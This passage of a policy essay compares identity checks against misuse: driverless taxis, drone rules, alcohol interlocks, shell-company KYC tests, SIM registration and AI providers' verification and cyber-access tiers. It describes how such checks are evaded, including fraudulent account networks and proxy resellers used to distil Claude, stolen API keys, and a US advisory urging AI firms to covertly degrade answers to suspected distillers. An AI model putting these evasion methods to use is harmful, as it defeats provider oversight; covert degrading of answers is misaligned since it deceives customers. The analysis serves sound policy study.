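The FAA had not published the final rule by 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that a White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. Until the FAA publishes it, outsiders can't tell how it differs from the proposal, under which a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would sometimes have to give way to a drone. The best clue is that the FAA reopened public comments in January specifically on right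 of way and on the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position. Those provisions seem more likely to have changed than the ones on supervisors and vetting.

### Bombs and getaway cars

The Guardian reported in July 2014 on an internal FBI assessment it had obtained, an early official warning that driverless cars could be misused. The FBI expected that a suspect fleeing in one would have both hands free, for example to shoot at pursuers. The Guardian also said someone might be able to override a car's safety features, fill it with explosives and send it to a target. The FBI expected the cars to help police too, such as by making it easier to follow a suspect's car.

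In these scenarios, the bomber and the gunman both want a car that will ignore traffic lights and police, but a company-run taxi is designed to obey them. A bomber could still use an unmodified taxi to carry a bomb at legal speeds, since nobody searches passengers' luggage. The bomber would have to book the ride, then load the bag in front of cameras, and the company could see that the passenger had left something behind. These obstacles might not deter someone who has a stolen account and doesn't mind appearing on video.

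The documented crimes involving driverless taxis are much less dramatic.

| Case | What happened | How police found the suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, March 2024 | A man got into the driver's seat of a Waymo and tried to drive it away | The controls did not respond, and Waymo called the police |
| Los Angeles, robbery | A suspect left in a Waymo after an altercation with a shop's security guard | The car pulled over for police lights and sirens |
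| San Francisco, January 2026 | A burglar used a Waymo to rob a yoga studio | Nobody identified after nearly six months |
| San Mateo, July 2026 | Teenagers fired gel beads from a Waymo while drinking | Waymo stopped the car and called the police |
| San Francisco, September 2026 | Two juveniles rode with a loaded rifle | Waymo alerted the police, who stopped the car |

In the 2024 case, a Waymo employee told the man through the car's communication system to get out, according to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024). He stayed, and the police arrested him. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Robbery suspect tries to get away in Waymo car* reports that when officers caught up with the robbery suspect's taxi, it stopped as instructed, whereas a human accomplice might have accelerated.

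In San Mateo, the car waited in a parking lot until officers came (Police1, *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*, 2026). The police then removed both teenagers safely (Ars Technica, *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys*, 2026). In the rifle case, officers found a loaded AR-style weapon when they stopped the taxi (*Waymo Alerts San Francisco Police to Armed Juveniles Riding in Driverless Vehicle*, 2026).

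A driverless taxi dropped a burglar off at a studio and idled outside. The burglar took an armload of men's activewear in less than three minutes, and the taxi left with the stolen clothes in the boot. Authorities believe it was the first case of its kind in the city. It was still unsolved in June, although the car had 29 cameras and the service required a credit card (The Independent's *Burglary suspect makes escape in self-driving Waymo* (2026)).

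Jalopnik's *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo* describes three obstacles the investigators faced. The account details that Waymo provided did not lead to the suspect, possibly because the account was fake or stolen. Waymo had erased the cabin footage before the police obtained a warrant. Video from the outside cameras still existed, but Waymo had blurred the faces for privacy. EVwire quotes the investigator, Sergeant Tim Faye, as saying, "I would think it would be easier to solve in a Waymo."

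In all four solved cases, the police caught the suspects still in the car because the company could notice, stop or contact the vehicle. They did not need a name from the passenger's account. In the one case where they did need it, the account did not lead them to the suspect. If the account was stolen, its real owner had unknowingly stood in for the passenger. Five cases are too few to show how often intervening through the company or tracing the account works. The sample is also skewed, because a passenger who carries drugs across town without attracting attention never appears in a report.

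### What private ownership changes

A taxi company can refuse a booking, close an account, stop a car and hand over a record of its route. It could also lose its fleet and permit, which gives it a reason to prevent crimes that don't harm it directly. Private owners can decide where their car goes and who rides in it, but California keeps a company responsible for the automation even after the company sells the car.

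| | Company-run taxi | Privately owned driverless car | Modified or home-built vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a trip | The company | The owner | The builder |
| Who can stop it remotely | Company staff | The manufacturer's remote staff | Possibly nobody |
| What a regulator can withdraw | The right to run the fleet | The right to use the automation | Nothing, until police find the vehicle |

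For privately owned cars, the California DMV requires the manufacturer to keep the automation switched off on public roads until the car has the latest validated updates. If the DMV suspends the permit, the automation must stop operating on public streets for every affected owner. The manufacturer must also run the emergency line. However, it knows less about how the car is used. Owners can refuse to let it collect personal information that the car does not need to drive safely, and it can't deny them the car if they refuse. The manufacturer's reports to the state on stranded private cars may omit the time, place and vehicle number.

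The important difference is therefore whether a company can still connect to the machine. Ownership matters mainly because owners have the time and privacy to break that connection. Many would probably try, as some Tesla owners did when they unlocked FSD in countries where it wasn't approved. A malicious owner could go further and disconnect the car from the network entirely, though the car would then lose updates and perhaps some functions.

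California law treats anyone who installs autonomous technology in an ordinary car as a manufacturer and requires them to have a permit. A hobbyist may apply for one or give up, but someone building a car bomb will ignore the requirement. The fleet rules only deny that person the most convenient vehicle. This still has some value, because the attacker must find a substitute that can navigate real streets unaided, but it will have less if capable driving software becomes easy to copy and install.

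### The company as a target and a witness

If a company can stop every car in its fleet, an intruder who breaks into the control system could do so too. This might strand hundreds of cars in traffic and block ambulances, far more disruption than a thief could cause with one stolen car. A hoaxer could also misdirect the fleet without breaking in, by sending false instructions. California defines an emergency message that clears an area as one sent by "commonly available communication methods", so a company that doesn't carefully verify the sender could send its cars away in response to a fake message.

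Operators reply that remote assistance gives an intruder less power than people imagine. In a 2024 description of its "fleet response" team, Waymo explained that staff answer the car's questions and suggest paths, while the software keeps control of the driving. On this account, the car would not follow an intruder's instruction to drive through a pedestrian. This is a good answer to the fear of remote-controlled ramming, but it does not cover an attack that only stops cars, since California's rules require remote staff to be able to stop them. It also does not cover software updates, through which an intruder could change the driving itself. California makes companies certify that their cars meet industry standards against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands", but a company's own certificate is weaker evidence than a test in which outsiders try to break in.

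Another objection is that a robotaxi films its passengers and everyone it passes, including people who never agreed to use it. According to EVwire, police routinely obtain footage from Waymos and Teslas and sometimes tow a car to preserve its video. In California, a private owner must give written approval before a car collects personal information that is not needed for safe driving, but a taxi company only has to give its passengers a written disclosure.

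Waymo's practices partly address this objection. It blurs faces in exterior video, deletes cabin footage after a time, and in the burglary case gave police the account and video under a search warrant. But the blurring and deletion also helped the burglar stay unidentified. Keeping all footage for longer would make such crimes easier to solve, but it would also mean storing recordings of many innocent trips. A narrower remedy is to preserve one car's footage as soon as the police ask, and release it only once they have a warrant. The police would still have to learn, before the footage is routinely deleted, that a driverless taxi was involved.

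## Alcohol interlocks, shell companies and SIM cards: older checks whose effects were measured

Driver monitoring, Remote ID and fleet rules have produced many counts of crashes, seizures and citations, but hardly any measurements of how much misuse they prevent. Researchers have studied the results of three older checks based on the same idea, that a machine or service should work only for a suitable or known person. An alcohol interlock checks that someone is present and sober by requiring a breath test before the car will start. Firms that set up companies for clients must check identities, as must sellers of SIM cards in many countries. Of the three, the interlock has the best results and the best evidence.

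### Breath tests and sober friends

Interlocks are mostly for people with drink-driving convictions. The driver blows into a mouthpiece, and the car won't start if the reading reaches a preset limit. *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions* (Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues, 2010) gives the typical limit as a blood alcohol level of 0.025%, compared with a legal limit of 0.08% in Maryland, where the researchers worked.

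A sober friend can defeat this first test by blowing into the mouthpiece outside the bar. Interlock programmes therefore require random retests while the engine is running (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004, *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*). To pass those, the friend would have to ride along, and could drive instead. Some interlocks also photograph whoever is blowing, so that staff can compare the picture with the driver. A data logger records every result and any attempt to start the car with the interlock disconnected, but the pictures and the log only help if somebody checks them.

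Substitution is harder to prevent, because a driver can use a car without an interlock, such as a spouse's. Maryland made it illegal for these drivers to drive any car without the device and printed the restriction in bold red letters on their licences, but a police officer would have to stop the driver to see it.

### Two randomised trials in Maryland

*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of 1,387 drivers who had at least two alcohol-related traffic violations in five years, or three in ten years. All had applied to get their licences back, and a medical board had judged them recovered enough to drive. The programme randomly chose 698 of them, who for one year could drive only cars with an interlock. The other 689 received the usual conditions, which for most meant reporting regularly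 to a probation monitor.

During that year, 2.4% of the interlock group and 6.7% of the control group committed another alcohol-related violation, so the programme reduced the risk by about 64%. In the following year, when drivers could remove the device, 3.5% of the interlock group and 2.6% of the control group did so, a difference that could be due to chance.

These percentages include everyone in each group, whether or not they complied. In the interlock group, 57% had the device installed, 23% signed a waiver because they did not own a car, and 7% had a waiver for part of the year and an interlock for the rest. The remaining 14% never complied, and their licences stayed suspended. More than a third of the group never fitted an interlock, so the 64% reduction reflects the whole programme, including the threat of suspension.

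The trial could count only violations that the authorities detected. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person drives drunk at least 200 times for each arrest. Random assignment reduces this problem, because drunk drivers in both groups should have had a similar chance of arrest. But drivers with a restricted licence may have driven less and more cautiously, which would have led to fewer arrests even if they sometimes drove drunk in another car.

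Rauch and colleagues repeated the experiment with more drivers and a two-year restriction.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 1,387 | 1,927 |
| Length of the restriction | 1 year | 2 years |
| Interlock group that never complied | 14% | 22% |
| Risk during the restriction, compared with the control group | 64% lower | 36% lower |
| Risk in an equal period afterwards | 33% higher (not statistically significant) | 26% lower |
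| Risk over the whole study | 36% lower | 32% lower |

The effect during the restriction was much smaller in the second trial. In the first, staff had monitored drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules. By the second, the staff had changed and there was practically no monitoring. Drivers disconnected the interlock, refused retests or repeatedly blew over the legal limit without consequence, and the agency then sent them a letter congratulating them on completing the programme.

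Rauch and colleagues believe this was the main reason for the smaller effect. The gap between the two groups kept widening over the two years, so they found no sign that drivers had grown used to the longer restriction. But Maryland also lowered its legal alcohol limit in October 2001, while the trial was under way, and policing may have changed in other ways. The trial did not randomly assign drivers to strict or lax monitoring, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

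### After the device comes off

The second trial is unusual in finding a benefit after the restriction ended. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed starts may have trained drivers not to drive after drinking. The finding is fragile because the reduction is 24% without statistical adjustments, which is borderline statistically significant.

Most other research has found that the benefit ends when the interlock is removed. Willis and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting effect in their review for the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical and public health evidence. According to Rauch and colleagues, interlock users reoffended less while they had the device in all 14 of the review's controlled trials, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. But only one trial, the first in Maryland, had assigned drivers at random. In the others, drivers who accepted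 an interlock may already have been more willing to change.

A later American review, *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, found strong evidence that interlocks reduce rearrests while they are installed. Rauch and colleagues give its median reduction as 73%. The evidence on crashes is more limited, but three studies suggest that alcohol-related crashes also fall.

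Measurements of drinking may explain why the benefit fades. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes a study of 300 Canadian offenders, in which researchers tested blood, hair and urine for signs of alcohol when the interlock was installed and again when it was removed. Over time, interlocks locked drivers out less often, but these offenders drank as much as before. They had apparently moved their drinking to times when they did not need the car, and nothing forces them to keep doing so once the interlock is gone.

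### Offenders who never fit one

Many offenders never install an interlock. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* reports that fewer than 10% chose the device when the alternative was a suspended licence. Many apparently preferred to drive while suspended, where the main risk was a police stop. Florida made the interlock a condition of getting a licence back, and one study found that 93% of eligible offenders installed it. Rauch and colleagues point out that the figure may be as low as 43%, depending on who counts as eligible, because many offenders never completed the other steps, such as paying old fines.

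In September 2009, about 180,000 interlocks were in use in the United States, where police made about 1.4 million drink-driving arrests a year. Requiring the device after every conviction can reach more drivers. New York has done this since its Child Passenger Protection Act of 2010, which covers every vehicle a convicted driver owns or operates.

The Maryland trials can't show how well such laws work, because they enrolled only repeat offenders who had applied for a licence. First offenders may be easier to influence, but fewer of them would have reoffended without an interlock. Compliance is also hard to judge. *Using Rural–Urban Continuum Codes (RUCCS) to Examine Alcohol-Related Motor Vehicle Crash Injury* found that in New York, interlock violations made up a smaller share of alcohol citations in the types of county with more alcohol-related crash injuries. Drivers there may have complied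 better, or the police may have missed more violations.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account, sign contracts and own property. Most are legal and harmless, but criminals use some to hide bribes, launder money or evade sanctions. International rules therefore require that authorities be able to find the person who really controls a company. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up companies for clients. These firms are supposed to verify a client's identity before serving them, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC).

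Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether these firms do so. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and what identity documents they would need. Every consultant wanted confidentiality and lower taxes. The team assigned different versions of the email at random:

- in the ordinary version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand;
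- in the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement;
- in the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities;
- other versions mentioned the identification rule, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

In 48% of their replies, providers did not ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a government photo ID, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents. One provider offered the terrorism-risk customer an anonymous company for an extra $25.

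The next table covers the international sample, which included only a few American firms. It gives the identification results as shares of replies, calculated from the published counts.

| Email | Number sent | No reply | Replies requiring no ID | Replies requiring certified ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,118 | 45% | 16% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 54% | 19% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58% | 13% | 37% |
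| Warning of penalties | 383 | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 50% | 12% | 28% |

The share of replies requiring certified ID barely changed for the corruption and terrorism versions, though it should have risen sharply under rules that call for closer scrutiny of riskier customers. Findley and colleagues write that providers who answered the corruption email were less likely to demand certified documents, but their percentages also count unanswered emails. Among replies alone, the difference is only about two percentage points, and the main change is that fewer providers replied.

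The email versions were assigned at random, so those extra non-replies look like a crude form of screening. But most non-replies had nothing to do with risk. When the team sent a harmless question to providers who had never replied, more than 90% ignored that too.

Shell company providers in rich countries were less likely to ask for identity documents than those in tax havens. Findley and colleagues calculated that a customer would have to approach an average of 25 providers in tax havens to get an offer with no identity documents required, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in the rich countries of the OECD. In the separate American sample, 42% of the providers who replied wanted no documents, and only ten replies met the international standard. The journal version, *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), also reports that firms in OECD countries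 complied significantly less than those in tax havens.

A customer who is determined to stay anonymous can try another provider. In the international sample, 8.4% of approaches succeeded. At that rate, emailing 20 providers gives about an 83% chance of at least one offer, assuming each provider decides independently. The check is therefore only a small obstacle to a malicious user, even though most providers do not offer an anonymous shell company.

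The experiment did not measure money laundering. The team never bought a company, so some providers might have asked for documents later. Others might have accepted a forged passport. Many providers also legally supply nominees, who appear in company records as directors or shareholders on behalf of the real owner. This is why the rules require the identity of the person who controls the company.

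### Ten years later, and at the banks

Governments tightened the rules considerably after the first experiment. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round from 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers that required no ID rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

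Public registers of company owners, promoted by Britain and the European Union, were one of the main reforms in that period. Owners must declare themselves but do not have to provide proof, and the British register contained an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" resident in "Heaven".

Banks have more to lose than small incorporation firms, since some have paid fines of billions of dollars. In a related experiment, the researchers set up a dozen real shell companies and used them to request accounts from 5,000 banks, in more than 15,000 emails (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*). They varied the country of incorporation to suggest different risks, and claimed annual revenue of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

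The banks were more likely to ignore or refuse companies with a link to terrorism financing, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Otherwise, neither risk nor revenue made much difference. About a third of the replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the real owner's, so a representative's passport might have been enough. Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest in the summary of *Banking bad?* (2024) that banks may be following routines instead of weighing each customer, which would explain why even the prospect of a large account did not change their behaviour. A bank that asks every customer for the same documents can show an inspector that it followed its procedure, even if the procedure does little to identify suspicious customers.

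### SIM cards in other people's names

Many governments require people to show identification before using a prepaid SIM card, so that police can trace a number to a person. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) states that there is no empirical evidence that this directly reduces crime. GSMA represents mobile operators, which have to run the checks and may lose customers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But independent researchers agree. ENACT (2020), a project on organised crime in Africa, found no evidence that registration reduces crime or helps law enforcement. The law journal article *Missed connections* calls supporters' evidence largely anecdotal and adds that some case studies show the opposite effect.

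A lack of good studies does not prove that SIM registration fails, so the civil liberties group Statewatch goes too far when it concludes that registration has no direct effect on crime (Statewatch, *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*). To measure an effect, researchers would need to compare crime in similar places with and without registration, or before and after a rule that took effect at different times in different regions. They would also need to separate crimes that depend on an anonymous phone, such as extortion calls, from crimes that do not.

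People can get around SIM registration in several ways. Statewatch points out that a criminal can ask somebody else to buy the card. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns of an underground market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards. ENACT found that Tanzanian law did not require operators to deregister customers who died, which left their details open to criminal use. A fingerprint taken at registration would not prevent this, because callers do not have to give it again when they make a call.

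Mexico introduced a SIM card registry in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after a policy assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the associated crimes, according to a GSMA report quoted by Statewatch. The Supreme Court struck down a later registry, PANAUT (Global Network Initiative, *La ampliación de la vigilancia estatal*).

A third scheme began in Mexico on 9 January 2026. Every mobile line must be linked to an identified person or company, which the regulator says will remove the anonymity that helps people commit crimes by phone (Mexico Business News, *CRT Issues Rules for Linking Mobile Lines to CURP, Photo ID* (2026)). The government particularly hopes to reduce extortion and fraud. A line not linked by its deadline can be used only for emergency and public assistance calls (Cuarto Poder, *Estas líneas deben registrarse antes del 30 de noviembre*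 (2026)).

By 5 December, users had linked 107.8 million lines, about 90% of the target (El Imparcial, *CRT reporta 107,828,727 líneas celulares vinculadas en México al 5 de diciembre* (2026)). The last deadlines were 15 December for numbers ending in 8 and 31 December for those ending in 9 (unomasuno, *Más de 2 millones de líneas celulares terminadas en 7* (2026)). Linking 90% is a much better result than the drone register's, and it suggests that suspending lines is an effective way to make people register. In August, the regulator suspended lines ending in 0 that had not been linked by the first deadline, and more than 3.6 million were working again within ten days (Riviera Maya News, *Mexico Reactivates 3.6 Million Suspended Cellphone Lines*).

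But the number of linked lines only measures registration, and it is too early to say whether extortion has fallen. The rules also let one person register up to ten lines, partly so that parents can register their children's phones (El Cronista, *Suspensión masiva de números de celular*). That means someone willing to sell their name could supply several criminals without exceeding the limit. The staggered deadlines could help researchers measure any effect on extortion if the authorities publish crime reports by the last digit of the caller's number.

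### Why the interlock did better

Comparing these checks can't isolate a single cause, because they differ in many ways and researchers measured different outcomes. They are also aimed at different people. A drink-driver usually wants to get home and intends no harm, so the misuse is careless even when it is habitual. Someone who buys an anonymous company to launder money is a malicious user who wants exactly what the check is meant to prevent. The interlock's advantage may be partly that its users have less reason to defeat it.

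How often a check is repeated probably matters too, because it affects what a stand-in costs. An interlock tests the driver at every start, whereas a SIM seller checks the buyer once. In an invented example, a stand-in charges $50 to register a SIM card in their own name, and the buyer can use the card for months. A driver who makes two trips a day would need a stand-in to blow into the interlock 730 times a year, which would cost $3,650 even at $5 a time. That excludes the retests, for which the stand-in has to be in the car.

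A single registration can still work if the person can't transfer it, as with the Danish DNA database. But a SIM card, a shell company or an AI account opened with a genuine passport can pass to someone else the next day. Repeating the check is one way to detect this, if it examines the person and not just the card or password.

The interlock trials also dealt with a known group of offenders. In the first Maryland trial, 6.7% of the control group committed a recorded violation within a year, so the programme targeted people who were fairly likely to reoffend. The agency had fewer than 700 interlock drivers to monitor and could suspend their licences. Mexico's registry covers over 100 million lines, and only a tiny share of them can belong to extortionists, so almost all the inconvenience and loss of privacy falls on innocent people. A check can still work without a small target group. The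 engine immobiliser worked even though it went into every new car, but it also tested for the right key at every start and required little effort from owners.

Whoever runs the check must also have a reason to do it properly. An incorporation firm earns a fee from each customer and, in many places, risks nothing by not asking for a passport. In *Global Shell Games*, several countries that license and supervise these firms had near-perfect compliance, which suggests that supervision helps. The study's randomly assigned emails provide some direct evidence. When an email to an American provider mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the disclosure rules, the share of approaches that led to an offer with no ID required fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Outside the United States, a warning about penalties under the international standard had no significant effect on such offers. The tax authority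 can pursue an American firm directly, while the international body that sets the standard works mainly through governments.

Nigeria put similar pressure on mobile operators. It fined MTN and closed some of the company's outlets for selling unregistered SIM cards, and other operators disconnected more than ten million illegal cards, according to the military news site StrategyPage (*Information Warfare*, 2017). Criminals then paid other people to buy registered cards and tell the police that the cards had been stolen. StrategyPage gives no figures for how often this happened. Fines can make an operator check every customer's identity, but they can't prevent a customer with genuine papers from giving the card to someone else.

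## Identity checks before access to AI models and computing power

An AI account, like a SIM card, can change hands after the identity check. But an AI company handles every request the account sends, so it can notice when a student's account produces as much traffic as a large firm's. In the best-documented cases of evasion, the checks at sign-up had failed and this kind of monitoring exposed the accounts.

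### What a company can check

| Evidence | What it can establish | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Whose card or bank account paid | The card may be stolen or shared |
| Government ID and selfie | That the applicant's face matches the document | The applicant may hand over the account afterwards |
| Company records | That a registered company exists | It may be a shell company |
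| Location | Where the connection appears to come from | A proxy can relay requests from another country |
| Stated purpose | What the applicant claims to be doing | Anyone can write a plausible answer |

None of this reveals what the applicant intends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them. Refusing all such requests would obstruct the people who defend computer systems, but answering them all would help attackers. Companies therefore use an applicant's identity and professional record as a rough guide to intent.

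### OpenAI: verification and Daybreak

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for developers who wanted its most advanced models through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and a product may require either or both. A business gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number. An individual shows an original, physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI rejects scans, photocopies and digital driving licences.

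OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. When the scheme began, a person could verify one every 90 days, according to a developer's forum post, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. The stricter limit makes stand-ins more expensive, because a person can sell their identity to OpenAI's customers only once.

OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity began on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. At first it relied on automated identity checks. OpenAI later added tiers for people who could also show they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products OpenAI launched in May. In August, OpenAI added two levels of access, Blue and Red (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026)).

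Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, since 1 October 2026 they have also needed a physical security key, a small device holding a sign-in secret that nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* had given the deadline as 1 September. Unlike a password, which a user can share with many people at once, a key has to be physically handed over, so the requirement should stop many account thieves but not an owner who lends the key.

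OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, "whether from misuse or misalignment", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. An identity check addresses only misuse and offers no protection if the model pursues something its user did not ask for.

### Anthropic: photo ID and proof of security work

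Anthropic began checking photo ID in April 2026, in what it called a "small number of cases" (Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*). An outside company, Persona, compares the document with a selfie. Anthropic can also ask for ID during what it calls routine platform integrity checks.

Security specialists face a more demanding process. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's two.

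| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and tests of fixes, with fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, with fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirmation of suspected vulnerabilities |
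| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and development of attack tools |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

People without approval can still use both companies' ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. Approved users still have some requests refused, and Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier.

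Anthropic requires more than a stated purpose for Red Team Access. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised qualifications, and supply a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public register. A criminal could buy a year-old shell company but would find it harder to recruit two qualified testers willing to attach their names to it. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government.

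Both programmes also guard against careless misuse. An employee might connect a less restricted model to a public chatbot, giving strangers the access granted to the company's staff. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator and then the user turn it on, and it forbids use in products for customers. Anthropic blocks its programme from a company's default workspace. If a company on the Red Team or Specialized tier exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit, which an honest administrator will probably notice quickly.

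A company's own verification process can also fail. OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals after correcting what it called a technical issue in its verification process, and asked them to apply again. It apologised but did not say how many accounts were affected or describe the fault.

### Stolen keys

An attacker can steal access to a verified account instead of persuading someone to lend it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attackers took API keys, which identify paying customers to an AI company's servers. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Even a perfect identity check would not have prevented this, because the key belonged to a real customer who did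 not know the attacker was using it.

Anthropic's security programme requires members to replace such keys at least every seven days. That would have cut the three weeks to one at most, unless the attacker could steal the replacement too. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys. But these rules cover only the programme's members, and a thief can look for a non-member's key.

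### Distillation as a test of account checks

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model thousands of questions or tasks, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that wants Claude's answers has to get around a location check.

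Such developers have money, technical skill and a strong interest in what lies behind the identity check, so they try much harder to get around it than a curious student would. American agencies, unlike Chinese officials, treat the practice as malicious misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

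| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, computer use and agents | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, technical infrastructure and its product schedule |

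The developers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

The pattern across accounts was easier to recognise. Hundreds of accounts sent variations on one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests with coordinated timing. Payment details had failed to keep these users out, but they later helped show that the accounts were connected.

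In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. Security research programmes attract fraudsters because any scheme that gives defenders extra access gives impostors a reason to pose as defenders.

The traffic continued. In a letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the national security publication Lawfare. By September, Anthropic was attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts, the radio station WDEZ reports. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added, but the larger one is more than nine times the February total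 for three developers. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but tighter verification clearly did not stop the traffic.

These campaigns mostly tested ordinary account checks. Anthropic was asking only a few users for photo ID, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a passport and selfie would work if every customer had to provide them. If each of 25,000 accounts needed its own stand-in, at the invented price of $50 used earlier for SIM cards, the total would be $1.25 million, which a large developer could afford. The harder part would be recruiting 25,000 people without any of them reporting it.

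### The American advisory and the Chinese reply

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it. The companies reached American models directly, through cloud providers and through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If one route was blocked, their software automatically switched to another.

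According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. DeepSeek updated V3 several times, so the agencies may have described real activity but given the wrong dates. The error still matters because readers can't inspect the evidence and have to trust the agencies' account of it.

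The agencies recommend three immediate actions for AI companies: look for suspicious behaviour, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance; share what they find; and subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. The recommendations for immediate action do not include stricter identity checks at sign-up. Altering answers could harm an honest customer whom a company wrongly suspects, because that customer would unknowingly receive worse answers.

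Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). At talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Anthropic itself accepts that it is, but that does not address the complaint about false accounts.

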